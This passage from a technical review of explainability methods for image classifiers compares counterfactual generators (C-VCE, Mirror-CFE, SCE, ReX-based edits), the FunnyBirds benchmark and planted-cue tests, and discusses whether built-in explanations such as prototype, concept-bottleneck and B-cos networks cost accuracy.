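On CheXpert, where the task was to tell fluid around the lungs from a normal X-ray, the diffusion classifiers labeled 84.5% to 86.1% of the images correctly. ResNet-50 reached 91.6%, and three transformer classifiers scored between 85.1% and 86.9%. On ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion reached 94.8%, compared with 93.6% for ResNet-50 and 95.9% for the best classifier, a Swin-B transformer. The test set had only about 1,000 images, so the difference between Stable Diffusion and Swin-B is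 about 11 images.

The example counterfactuals came from another diffusion model, a U-Net that correctly classified 91.8% of the skin images and 84.5% of the X-rays. The model with the favourable accuracy on ISIC therefore did not produce the published explanations.

Classifying one image takes 3.72 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. The time grows with the number of classes because every label needs its own 501 reconstructions. At the same rate, choosing among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take about half an hour per image. The votes also provide a measure of uncertainty. When Favero and colleagues excluded the 45% of images with the most uncertain votes, Stable Diffusion's accuracy rose to 100% on ISIC and 95% on CheXpert.

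### C-VCE

C-VCE, the method of *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, places a concept layer inside a diffusion model. The model uses a U-Net, a network that compresses its input and then expands it, to remove noise from the code of an autoencoder. At the U-Net's narrowest point, the concept layer predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses these predictions to remove the noise. To make a counterfactual, the user changes a prediction, for example "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the network continues with the new value.

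Unlike an ordinary concept bottleneck, this network has connections that carry image details around the concept layer, because a list of attributes would not be enough to rebuild a face. The layer that expands the concepts also receives the original features. Changing a concept therefore influences the result but does not fully determine it.

Like MaskDiME, C-VCE limits the edit with a mask that it recomputes from gradients at every step. Inside the mask, the network follows the new concept, and outside it, the method pulls the code back towards the original. The concept layer and the U-Net make the edit, but in the paper's overview, a separate classifier supplies the gradients for the mask and so helps determine where the edit may take place.

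The paper compares C-VCE with L-DVCE, the latent version of DVCE, on smiles in CelebA. C-VCE changed pixels by 0.0156 on average, 31% less than L-DVCE's 0.0227. Some of this reduction may come from the mask rather than the concept layer, and no experiment separates their effects. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's. L-DVCE had the higher flip rate, at 99.8% against 97.9%. When the researchers strengthened L-DVCE's edits, it produced glowing teeth and white patches, while C-VCE's images remained natural.

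Because an outside classifier judged the smiles, the flip rates do not show whether C-VCE's own concept layer would recognise them. The other models also differ in how their developers checked the new class:

| Model | What computes the class | What makes the counterfactual | Check of the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECINN | Nearest class mean | Shift between average codes, then the inverse network | The same network, in examples |
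| Clarity | Small classifiers on the code | Search with these classifiers, then a decoder | The same classifiers, on the code only |
| Attri-Net | Weighted sum of the map | The same map, added to the X-ray | No flip rate |
| Counterfactual concept bottleneck | Class predictor on the concepts | Additional network, then the same predictors | The same class predictor, on the concepts |
| Diffusion classifier | Reconstruction error for each label | The same network with another label | No flip rate |
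| C-VCE | Concept layer | U-Net with a changed concept, inside a mask | Outside classifier |

### Adding beards to women

The C-VCE paper also reports a test that used both methods to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The outside classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's images but in only 1.3% of C-VCE's. The paper describes L-DVCE's beards as pasted on and argues that C-VCE is faithful to the data because it does not produce such a rare combination.

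C-VCE altered the faces but did not produce a recognisable beard. The average pixel change was 0.0182, more than for the smiles, although the autoencoder's reconstruction errors account for part of both figures. C-VCE's edits follow the correlations in the training data. In another test, the researchers asked for a male face, and the model removed makeup but kept long hair, which some men in the dataset also have.

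This is a strength when the goal is to show what typical members of a class look like. But someone who wants to know whether a beard detector relies on gender needs to see how it labels images of women with beards. L-DVCE's images provide some evidence on this question, even if they look artificial, because the outside classifier accepted most of the beards. C-VCE's images provide almost none, because they mainly show which faces the generator can produce. Building the concepts into the generator has therefore not removed the uncertainty about what an edit reflects.

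*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that the most informative counterfactual for checking a classifier is a nearby image that the classifier itself accepts as the target class, which may not be the most realistic one. Its method therefore uses no generator and builds the changes from image evidence already shown to be what the classifier relies on. C-VCE fails the beard test by the paper's standard for an informative counterfactual.

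## Which explanation is truer to the classifier's decision?

Critics of post-hoc counterfactuals object that most of them use one black box, an image generator, to explain another. If the counterfactual adds makeup to a face, for example, the makeup may come from the generator's biases rather than from the classifier. Defenders answer that the classifier itself labels the generated image, so a changed label is a fact about the classifier however the image was made.

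Both sides can be right, because a flip proves only that the edit as a whole is enough to change the label. Suppose a classifier gives a face a score difference of 2.94 in favour of "smiling", or 95% confidence, and a generator then closes the mouth and removes the makeup. The difference falls by 3.5 to −0.56, and the confidence drops to 36%. The pictures and the flip would be the same whether the mouth accounted for the entire fall, the makeup did, or each accounted for half.

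Undoing one part of the edit distinguishes these cases. Restoring the makeup leaves the confidence at 36% if only the mouth mattered, returns it to 95% if only the makeup mattered, and raises it to 77% if each contributed half. Saifullah and colleagues similarly restored scanned documents patch by patch. This is harder with a face because the makeup and mouth overlap, and a badly restored patch produces an image unlike any in the classifier's training data.

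Bender and colleagues change one feature at a time. They argue that a step straight across the boundary of a blond-hair classifier can alter hair colour, makeup and gender together. The newest version of DiDAE takes a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's feature space and ranks them by how many edits along each one flip the real classifier's decision, counting only edits that also change the intended feature.

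They tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. A direction for rail tracks ranked near the top, with 40 such flips. Its automatic label was "tracks", but the pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. One round of retraining against this shortcut raised the average accuracy over the combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This improvement is evidence that the tracks had influenced the classifier, and a flip alone could not have provided that evidence.

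### Mirror-CFE

Chowdhury and colleagues tie the counterfactual more closely to the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, has no encoder of its own. It takes the feature vector z that the trained classifier computes and treats the flat boundary between two classes as a mirror. Let w be the target class's weights minus the original class's weights, and b the same difference between their constants. The method moves z to

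z_k = z − 2k · (w · z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary. At k = 1 it is the reflection of z, where the two classes have swapped confidences, so 95% for a closed mouth becomes 95% for an open one. (The paper's printed formula lacks one division by the length of w, which a true reflection requires.) This move from z is the same step as the GdVAE's Euclidean counterfactual, applied to an existing classifier. With more than two classes, the other classes can interfere, and a numerical search has to correct the reflection's position.

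Up to this point the method needs no generator, and z_k is exactly the nearest feature vector with the requested confidence. But a feature vector is not a picture, so Mirror-CFE trains a decoder to draw it. The classifier has to give the drawn image the confidence computed for z_k, and encoding the image has to return z_k. A discriminator checks realism. The penalty that replaced plain pixel distance, after the decoder had started to produce adversarial noise, compares ratios:

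|x_k − x_t| / |x − x_k| ≈ ‖z_k − z_t‖ / ‖z − z_k‖

x is the original image, x_k the counterfactual and x_t a real image of the target class. If z_k is twice as far from z_t as from z, x_k should also differ about twice as much from x_t as from x. Training allows a deviation of 20%.

The classifier's confidence in the decoder's images differed from the intended confidence by only 1.4 percentage points on average on MNIST, 2.4 on FashionMNIST and 1.5 on microscope images of blood cells. However, a decoder could also reach the intended confidence by adding invisible noise, so Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual and classified it again. The table gives the share of images in the target class before and after blurring. PGD is an ordinary adversarial attack, and ExpGAN is a generator trained to produce images that cross the classifier's decision boundary.

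| Method | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | FashionMNIST, before | FashionMNIST, after | Blood cells, before | Blood cells, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, first flip | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

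Mirror-CFE does best on digits and clothes, but the blood cell results expose a weakness in the test. PGD isn't designed to make meaningful changes, yet 99% of its blood cell images keep the target label after blurring. Mirror-CFE's first flips, the images just past the boundary, raise the same doubt. On digits, they show small, sensible changes to the strokes, and one T-shirt grows sleeves as it becomes a pullover. But Chowdhury and colleagues themselves call the first flips on blood cells and most other clothes adversarial, although 99% of first flips there pass the blur test. A high score therefore rules out only noise fine enough for the blur to remove.

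These odd first flips may be accurate, and the classifier may relabel a coat as a shirt after almost no visible change. Or the decoder may have failed to draw the change that flipped the label. The tests do not distinguish between these two explanations. The pictures become clearer as k approaches 1, but by then the step is twice as long as the one that reaches the boundary.

The gradual series can still be informative. For a handwritten 4 that the classifier had mistaken for a 9, the top of the digit bent upwards when k was nearly 0.8, and the confidence in "4" rose sharply. This suggests that the top of the digit had caused the mistake.

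The method's edits to blood cells match known differences in the nucleus and surrounding cytoplasm, which Chowdhury and colleagues also take as support for the method. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why such a match is weak evidence. A faithful explanation describes the model, and an accurate model need not work the way the world does. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge therefore tests its faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the same features as experts. If the classifier used the colour of the stain, a biologically correct edit would misrepresent how it made its decision.

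On larger images, the decoder produced blurry pictures, apparently because the classifier's features had lost the fine detail. Chowdhury and colleagues added skip connections, which carry features from earlier layers straight to the decoder. With skip connections alone, the decoder could copy the original face, and only 3% of the counterfactuals reached the target class. They therefore added another network that edits the passed features to fit z_k, and a heatmap that limits where changes may occur. With both, 94% of the faces reached the target class and the FID was 9.0. Without the heatmap, 78% reached it and the FID was 40.1.

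With these additions, part of the critics' objection applies again. Because the vector z is an average over all positions in the classifier's last feature grid, many different grids produce the same z. Mirror-CFE adds the same shift at every position, and the heatmap determines where the picture changes. The classifier's boundary sets the direction and length of the shift, but much of what the viewer sees depends on trained networks and the heatmap.

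### Counterfactuals without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses no generator. It starts from images that the classifier labels as diseased and finds the pixels responsible for that label. A tool called ReX divides an image into four parts, blacks out different combinations of them and records which combinations keep the label. It then subdivides the parts that matter, and repeats the procedure from other random divisions. The result is a small set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is black. In what the paper calls a complete explanation, blacking out these pixels in the original image also changes the label.

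For an image that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and takes the pixel values from its explanation. It places a small rectangle at the same location in the healthy image and moves each pixel inside it a little towards the nearest of those values. Then it runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it moves the pixels further, and if that fails, it enlarges the rectangle. Finally, it smooths the edges.

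The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. Since a large enough change can flip the label of almost any image, they counted a flip only if the altered image stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, 85% of the brain scans changed class within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model also flipped most labels, but with much larger changes, and they flipped more skin photographs than the new method only at greater distances. The GAN's counterfactuals resembled one another far more than the originals did, apparently because, as critics of generators fear, it had learned to turn every image into much the same picture.

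One weakness of the method is that it sorts the borrowed values and discards their arrangement, so the rectangle receives the brightness of a tumour but not its shape. Such a patch may work like an adversarial one, and the researchers report no test with blurring or a second classifier. ReX also relies on partly blackened images, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The researchers accept that the patch need not look like disease, because an auditor should know if a meaningless patch produces the answer "tumour". The method's real advantage is that its edits are small. When only one small rectangle changes, few visible changes could account for the flip.

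### The nearest flip or the main trend

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* takes the opposite view of such patches. It adapts three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems. Fidelity means that the edit is plausible and that the classifier's strong response to it reflects the main way its output varies, not a local irregularity. Understandability means that few features change. Sufficiency means that the explanation gives enough information to act on, which for images requires several different counterfactuals.

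The paper's method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, while a diffusion model keeps the image plausible. It restores the original image outside the important regions after every step and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. It then locks the features it changed and searches for a different edit that changes the prediction in the same way. For one smiling face, it found two edits, one that covered the smile with heavy makeup and one that outlined the face in black without altering the smile. A viewer who saw only one of these edits would not know that the prediction could change without it.

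To score understandability and sufficiency, the researchers run a separate network that rates 40 facial attributes before and after each edit. If Δ lists the changes, the scores are

sparsity = 1 − average |Δ| / max |Δ|

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

The average excludes the largest change, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ come from two counterfactuals for the same photograph. On smiles, SCE's diversity was 72.9%, compared with at most 42.4% for ACE, DiME and FastDiME.

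Fidelity here is the share of flips that also flip a second network, which imitates the classifier. On hair colour, SCE scored 97.8%, compared with 80.4% for ACE, 64.1% for DiME and 52.3% for FastDiME. On smiles, ACE scored 98.0% and SCE 92.6%. The test may favour SCE because SCE takes its gradients from an imitation of the same classifier. SCE's search also needed smoothing. Without it, the flip rate on a dataset of simple squares dropped from 100% to 2%.

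These papers disagree partly about what an explanation should be faithful to. If an invisible change makes a classifier relabel a face as "not smiling", the relabelling is real but reveals little about how the classifier sorts ordinary photographs. An auditor looking for vulnerabilities needs the smallest change that flips the label, even if the result is ugly. Someone asking why a photograph received its label is better served by the main trend in the classifier's behaviour, and SCE's smoothing is designed to hide the irregularities that the auditor wants to find.

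### The encoder in a self-explainable model

The argument about generators does not apply to self-explainable classifiers, but their simple rule makes only the step from the encoder's features to the decision transparent. The experiments with mismatched prototypes and leaking concepts showed that the rule can add up the numbers correctly even when the words or pictures attached to them are misleading.

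Researchers have begun to test directly whether a prototype's score depends only on the image region it highlights. *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses a benchmark that makes adversarial changes only outside that region. If the score depended on the region alone, these changes would not affect the explanation or the prediction.

Concept models make the equivalent error when they infer a concept from the class. Koh and colleagues' use of the same concept labels for every image of a species encourages this, and *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) notes that such labelling is still standard. *SUB* (2025) tests for the error with synthetic photographs that change one attribute of a known species, such as a European goldfinch with a black crown. A model that predicts crown colour from the crown itself should predict black, whereas one that recognises the species first will tend to predict the goldfinch's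 usual colour.

### FunnyBirds

Comparing both kinds of method on the same scale requires images in which the experimenter can remove one thing and leave everything else unchanged. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a dataset of such images, using computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, chosen from 26 models, and each of the 50 species is a unique combination. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a beak doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. This avoids the problem with blacking out pixels, which can make a classifier behave strangely.

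The benchmark translates every explanation into one importance score per part. For a heatmap, this is the total colour within the part. The experimenter then removes the parts one at a time and records how far the score of the correct species falls. Correctness compares the two rankings:

correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation)

Suppose removing the beak lowers the classifier's output the most, followed by the tail, wings, eyes and feet. An explanation that ranks the parts in this order scores 1, the reverse order scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. Completeness measures whether the explanation marks the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts belonging to each, and random guessing would again score 0.5.

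Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of method and network and reported very poor results for ProtoPNet, including a correctness of 0.24, which would mean it tended to rank the parts backwards. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code. Correcting it raised ProtoPNet's correctness to 0.75. They also objected that the benchmark drew ProtoPNet's explanations as rectangles, which can cover almost the whole bird, while other methods had detailed heatmaps. With ProtoPNet's own similarity maps, correctness rose to 0.83.

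The table shows selected results. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE are post-hoc heatmap methods. B-cos, ProtoPNet and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, have built-in explanations. The completeness figures for the corrected ProtoPNet come from applying the benchmark's formula to its separate scores.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
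| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B-cos | Modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet, original code | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, rectangles | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
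| ProtoPNet, corrected, similarity maps | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The correction reverses one of the benchmark's conclusions. With similarity maps, ProtoPNet scores higher on correctness than any combination in the original study, and well above the 0.53 to 0.59 of the post-hoc heatmaps on an ordinary ResNet-50. This is the best evidence so far that a built-in explanation can be truer to the decision than a post-hoc one. But ProtoPNet's contrastivity is still poor. Although its maps show fairly well which parts matter for the predicted species, they barely distinguish the parts that support one species from those that support another.

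The encoder also makes a large difference. In a separate implementation, Opłatek and colleagues measured a correctness of 0.73 for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169. All three versions added up the similarities by the same rule, but the maps from the VGG19 and DenseNet-169 versions ranked the parts no better than chance. Those two versions had higher contrastivity, however, at 0.80 and 0.67 against 0.50 for ResNet-50.

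Hesse and colleagues also checked whether ProtoPNet's comparisons make sense to people. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 shared a body part with the prototype they supposedly resembled. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% included four or five parts. These patches were rectangles, so the same objection may apply, but users of the original ProtoPNet see rectangles too. An explanation can therefore rank the parts correctly and still include comparisons that make no sense to people.

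The study covered only one counterfactual method, Goyal and colleagues' region swapping. When two birds differed in one part and stood in the same pose, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions with no part in common. When they differed in about four parts, it made 2.75 such swaps. Later work has mainly extended the evaluation of prototype networks. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds self-explainable classifiers from foundation models, notes that ProtoPNet was the only prototype network in the original benchmark, and *ProtoQuant* compares its method with several other prototype networks. Including a counterfactual generator would require measuring how much its edit changes each part.

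The scale is also limited because removing parts one by one assumes that each contributes separately, which may be false for a network that responds to combinations of parts. Hesse and colleagues advise caution when comparing different types of explanation, since turning a prototype or a heatmap into part scores requires choices. The dispute over rectangles shows how much those choices matter.

### Classifiers with a planted cue

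FunnyBirds measures what a classifier happens to have learned. In a stricter test, the experimenter chooses beforehand what the classifier should learn. The experimenter plants a cue in the training data, such as a tag that appears mostly on smiling faces, confirms that the classifier relies on it, and then checks whether the explanation reveals it.

The confirmation matters because a planted cue can affect the maps for other findings too. When Sun and colleagues added a line of text to X-rays with enlarged hearts, the text also appeared faintly in Attri-Net's average map for fluid in the lungs. The two findings often occur together, so the model had learned to use the text for both.

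*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* reports three planted-cue tests of post-hoc methods. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of face images correlates with smiling. In another, called Square, the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square but learns to use the background. The third uses Camelyon17 tissue samples, with all the malignant ones from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

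To test whether the counterfactuals expose the cue, a simulated user with perfect knowledge corrects their labels, and the classifier is retrained with them. The gain is the percentage of errors that retraining removes on data without the misleading correlation. A negative gain means more errors than before. All results in the table are for ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Method | Tag, flip rate | Tag, gain | Square, flip rate | Square, gain | Camelyon17, flip rate | Camelyon17, gain |
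|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 93.0 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 8.3 | 24.0 | −3.3 | 77.5 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 53.0 | 22.0 |

The flip rate is a poor guide to whether an explanation shows the cue the classifier relies on. DiME flipped 88.5% of the faces with tags, but learning from its images removed only 3% of the errors. On Camelyon17, DiME had the highest flip rate and made the classifier worse, while SCE had the lowest and helped most. On Square, DiME's edits changed the classifier's decision for about a third of the images, but DiME scored zero for changing the background, the feature the classifier mainly relied on.

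An explanation can also fail by highlighting a cue that the classifier does not use. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise shapes and added a bright pixel to the corner of one class of images only after training. Several common heatmap methods then marked the pixel as important. Tan and colleagues assume that the pixel has no effect on the decision because the network never learned it. This assumption needs checking, because a network can react to something it never saw in training, and if it did so here, the heatmaps would be correct.

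It is also unclear how well post-hoc methods expose a spurious cue that nobody suspects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that they may be ineffective for this purpose, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may detect such cues.

A decisive experiment would combine these tests. It would train an ordinary classifier and a self-explainable one on the same images with the same planted cue, and a control version of each on images where the cue appears at random. Pasting the cue onto test images and removing it would measure how much each classifier relies on it, without a generator. A good explanation would reveal the cue for the first pair but not for the controls. Joshi and colleagues used such a control for their hair-colour classifiers, but only with a post-hoc method.

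The cues should include some that fill the whole image, such as the colour of a stain or the compression that ProtoPNet's explanations failed to reveal. The people who judge the explanations should not know which cue to look for.

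## Does a built-in explanation cost accuracy?

A post-hoc method doesn't change a classifier's accuracy, but a self-explainable model is restricted, for example to using only prototypes or named concepts, and this may cause mistakes. The GdVAE's accuracy ranged from equal to a black box's on faces to about four points lower on CIFAR-10.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, where simple and complex models often score about the same. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Predictions improved much more when the team interpreted the results and corrected the data. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy,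 and that prototype networks have been approximately as accurate as the networks they came from.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. With a finite dataset, many different models usually come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a model people can understand. The argument does not guarantee that such a model exists, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can be computationally hard.

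Others expect lower accuracy because a concept bottleneck discards information, and named concepts rarely determine the class completely, as Almudévar and colleagues note. Models can compensate by leaking other information through their concept scores. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes-or-no concepts resist this leakage but significantly reduce accuracy.

Every classifier discards information, and this does not in itself reduce accuracy. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 200 bird species, and the 112 attributes that concept models use for birds could in principle distinguish far more. How much accuracy a concept model loses depends on whether the attributes visible in a photograph are the ones that separate the species.

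If Rudin is right, the accuracy gap for images will be close to zero once developers put as much work into the self-explainable model as into the black box. The opposing view implies that the gap will grow as the model is restricted further, and that a concept model as accurate as the black box is getting information from somewhere other than its concepts.

### What makes a comparison fair

These predictions concern two classifiers that differ only in the restriction, but the classifiers compared in published results often differ in much more. On CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet classifies 79.2% of the photographs correctly and a linear layer on top of DINOv2 classifies 89.6%, which suggests that a built-in explanation lowers accuracy by 10.4 points. But *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) reports 88.3% for its self-explainable classifier and 83.9% for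 an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests a gain of 4.4 points. In both cases, the more accurate classifier uses DINOv2, a foundation model that learned its features from a large collection of unlabelled images. A fair comparison therefore needs the same training data and the same backbone, the network that computes the features.

A fair comparison also needs equal effort on both models. Rudin points out that researchers have developed many tricks for training ordinary networks but not yet for prototype networks, and that comparing a decision tree from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would prove nothing. Extra effort can also favour the self-explainable model, for example if researchers start from a trained black box and train it further.

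### Recent figures

The table compares self-explainable classifiers with black boxes that share their backbone. ProtoFM, the model from *Tell me why*, compares image patches with learned prototypes, 74 of them for CUB. DINO-QPM computes 50 features per patch, averages each over the image and scores each class by summing only five of these averages. The scores for Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features, so the choice between these species depends on the remaining feature of each. QPM is the older version of DINO-QPM, for ordinary networks. B-cos networks and KMEx are explained below. Figures are accuracy in percent, except for the chest X-rays, where they are AUC multiplied by 100.

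| Self-explainable model | Backbone | Test | Self-explainable | Black box | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFM | DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | CUB | 86.3 | 89.6 | −3.3 |
| ProtoFM | DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | Stanford Cars | 92.4 | 88.2 | +4.2 |
| ProtoFM | RAD-DINO, frozen | RSNA chest X-rays | 86.1 | 88.4 | −2.3 |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | CUB | 88.3 | 87.9 | +0.4 |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | Stanford Cars | 94.0 | 91.7 | +2.3 |
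| QPM | ResNet-50 | CUB | 82.9 | 83.9 | −1.0 |
| B-cos, from scratch | ViT-B | ImageNet | 74.4 | 75.3 | −0.9 |
| B-cos, from scratch | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 77.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 |
| B-cos, converted | ViT-B | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| B-cos, converted | ResNet-50, older weights | ImageNet | 76.5 | 76.1 | +0.4 |
| B-cos, converted | ResNet-50, newer weights | ImageNet | 77.3 | 80.9 | −3.6 |
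| KMEx | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 85.6 | −0.3 |

Most gaps are smaller than five points, and in several cases the self-explainable model is more accurate. However, the gaps in the DINOv2 rows depend heavily on the choice of black box. DINOv2's developers reached 89.6% on CUB with a linear layer that could use up to four layers of the network. Zimmermann and colleagues reached 87.9% with a linear layer that used only the network's final summary vector. DINO-QPM beats the weaker baseline by 0.4 points, or about 23 test photographs, and trails the stronger one by 1.3. On cars, the linear layer trained by Zimmermann and colleagues is the stronger baseline, and ProtoFM leads it by 0.7 points, compared with 4.2 points over the one trained by DINOv2's developers.

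Unlike the linear layers, DINO-QPM also has a small nonlinear network after the backbone. Before Zimmermann and colleagues imposed the five-feature rule, their model scored 78.1% on CUB. Imposing the rule and training again raised accuracy by ten points, so the restriction seems to have helped here. None of these baselines used a retrained DINOv2, and retraining it might have made the black box more accurate.

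ProtoFM's loss of 2.3 points on medical images is moderate. A loss may even be desirable if the missing points came from features unrelated to disease, as Attri-Net's developers suspected when expert guidance lowered its score. The less accurate model may then be the better choice for another hospital. Such shortcuts raise scores on a test set from the same source as the training data, so testing on it exaggerates the loss from preventing their use.

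### Concept models that use only their concepts

The best evidence that a built-in explanation lowers accuracy comes from concept models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how accurate a bird classifier could be using only its concepts. They gave several classifiers the attributes a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was 37.5% accurate, whereas widely used concept models that take the photographs as input exceed 70%.

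The difference does not prove that the concept models use information beyond the concepts. Only one person annotated each photograph, so the labels contain mistakes, and a yes-or-no label for "curved beak" leaves out how curved the beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point rather than a strict limit.

They then varied how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. After training a concept model, they froze its scores and trained a separate classifier to predict the species from them. With a ResNet-50, whose features can draw on most of the image, this classifier was right 72% of the time. With a BagNet, which computes each score from a small patch, it was right only 43% of the time. Part of the drop may be because BagNet is a weaker network, but 43% is close to the accuracy that the human annotations support. Training the concepts together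 with the species raised species accuracy again but made the concepts less accurate.

The opposing view predicts this pattern. The concept scores lose 29 points of accuracy when they can no longer use information from the whole bird, which suggests that much of their usual accuracy comes from recognising the species as a whole. Saralajew and colleagues do not regard all leakage as a defect, because an incomplete list of concepts may make some of it necessary. But matching a black box's accuracy on CUB is poor evidence that a concept model's concepts are sufficient.

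Foundation models have not removed the accuracy gap for concept models. Shi, Yan and Oikarinen built a concept model on CLIP in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). It was on average 3.94% less accurate than CLIP after adaptation to the target dataset, and the gap was 9.84% without adaptation.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks restrict the calculation in every layer so that its result is easier to trace back to the pixels, without using concepts or prototypes. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the idea, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to transformers and other modern architectures.

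An ordinary linear unit computes w · x, which can be large because the input x resembles the weights w or merely because the numbers are large. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1, the unit is linear. If ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the input (5, 0) gives an output of 5. The input (3, 4) has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit reaches its maximum output only if its weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify a class.

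For a given input, the cosine factors are just numbers, and each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. If a_j is the input to layer j, a network with L layers computes

f(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W_2(a_2) · W_1(x) · x = W(x) · x

The product of the matrices is a single matrix W(x), so the whole network is equivalent to one linear map that depends on the image. Each class has one row in this matrix. Multiplying the row's entries by the corresponding pixel values gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. The row tends to look like the object when displayed as an image.

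An ordinary network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, can likewise be reduced to W(x) · x + b(x). The matrix W(x) is hard for people to interpret, and the bias term b(x) is not attributed to any pixel, even though it can determine which of two classes scores higher. B-cos networks therefore remove the biases. Their transformer versions still add position information that the pixel contributions do not cover.

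The map is exact only for the image being explained. Editing that image also changes W(x), so the contributions do not show which edit would change the label.

The exponent B sets the strength of the restriction, so varying it shows the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the explanations better at locating the right object. On ImageNet, with ordinary training, a B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 points less accurate than the standard version. With a longer training procedure, the gap was 1.4 points for ResNet-50 and 5.0 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned that procedure for ConvNeXt, so unequal tuning may explain part of the difference.

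Model size mattered more for transformers. The smallest B-cos transformer lost 10.3 points of accuracy, while the largest lost 0.7. A version that begins with a few convolutional layers gained 0.3 points at one size.

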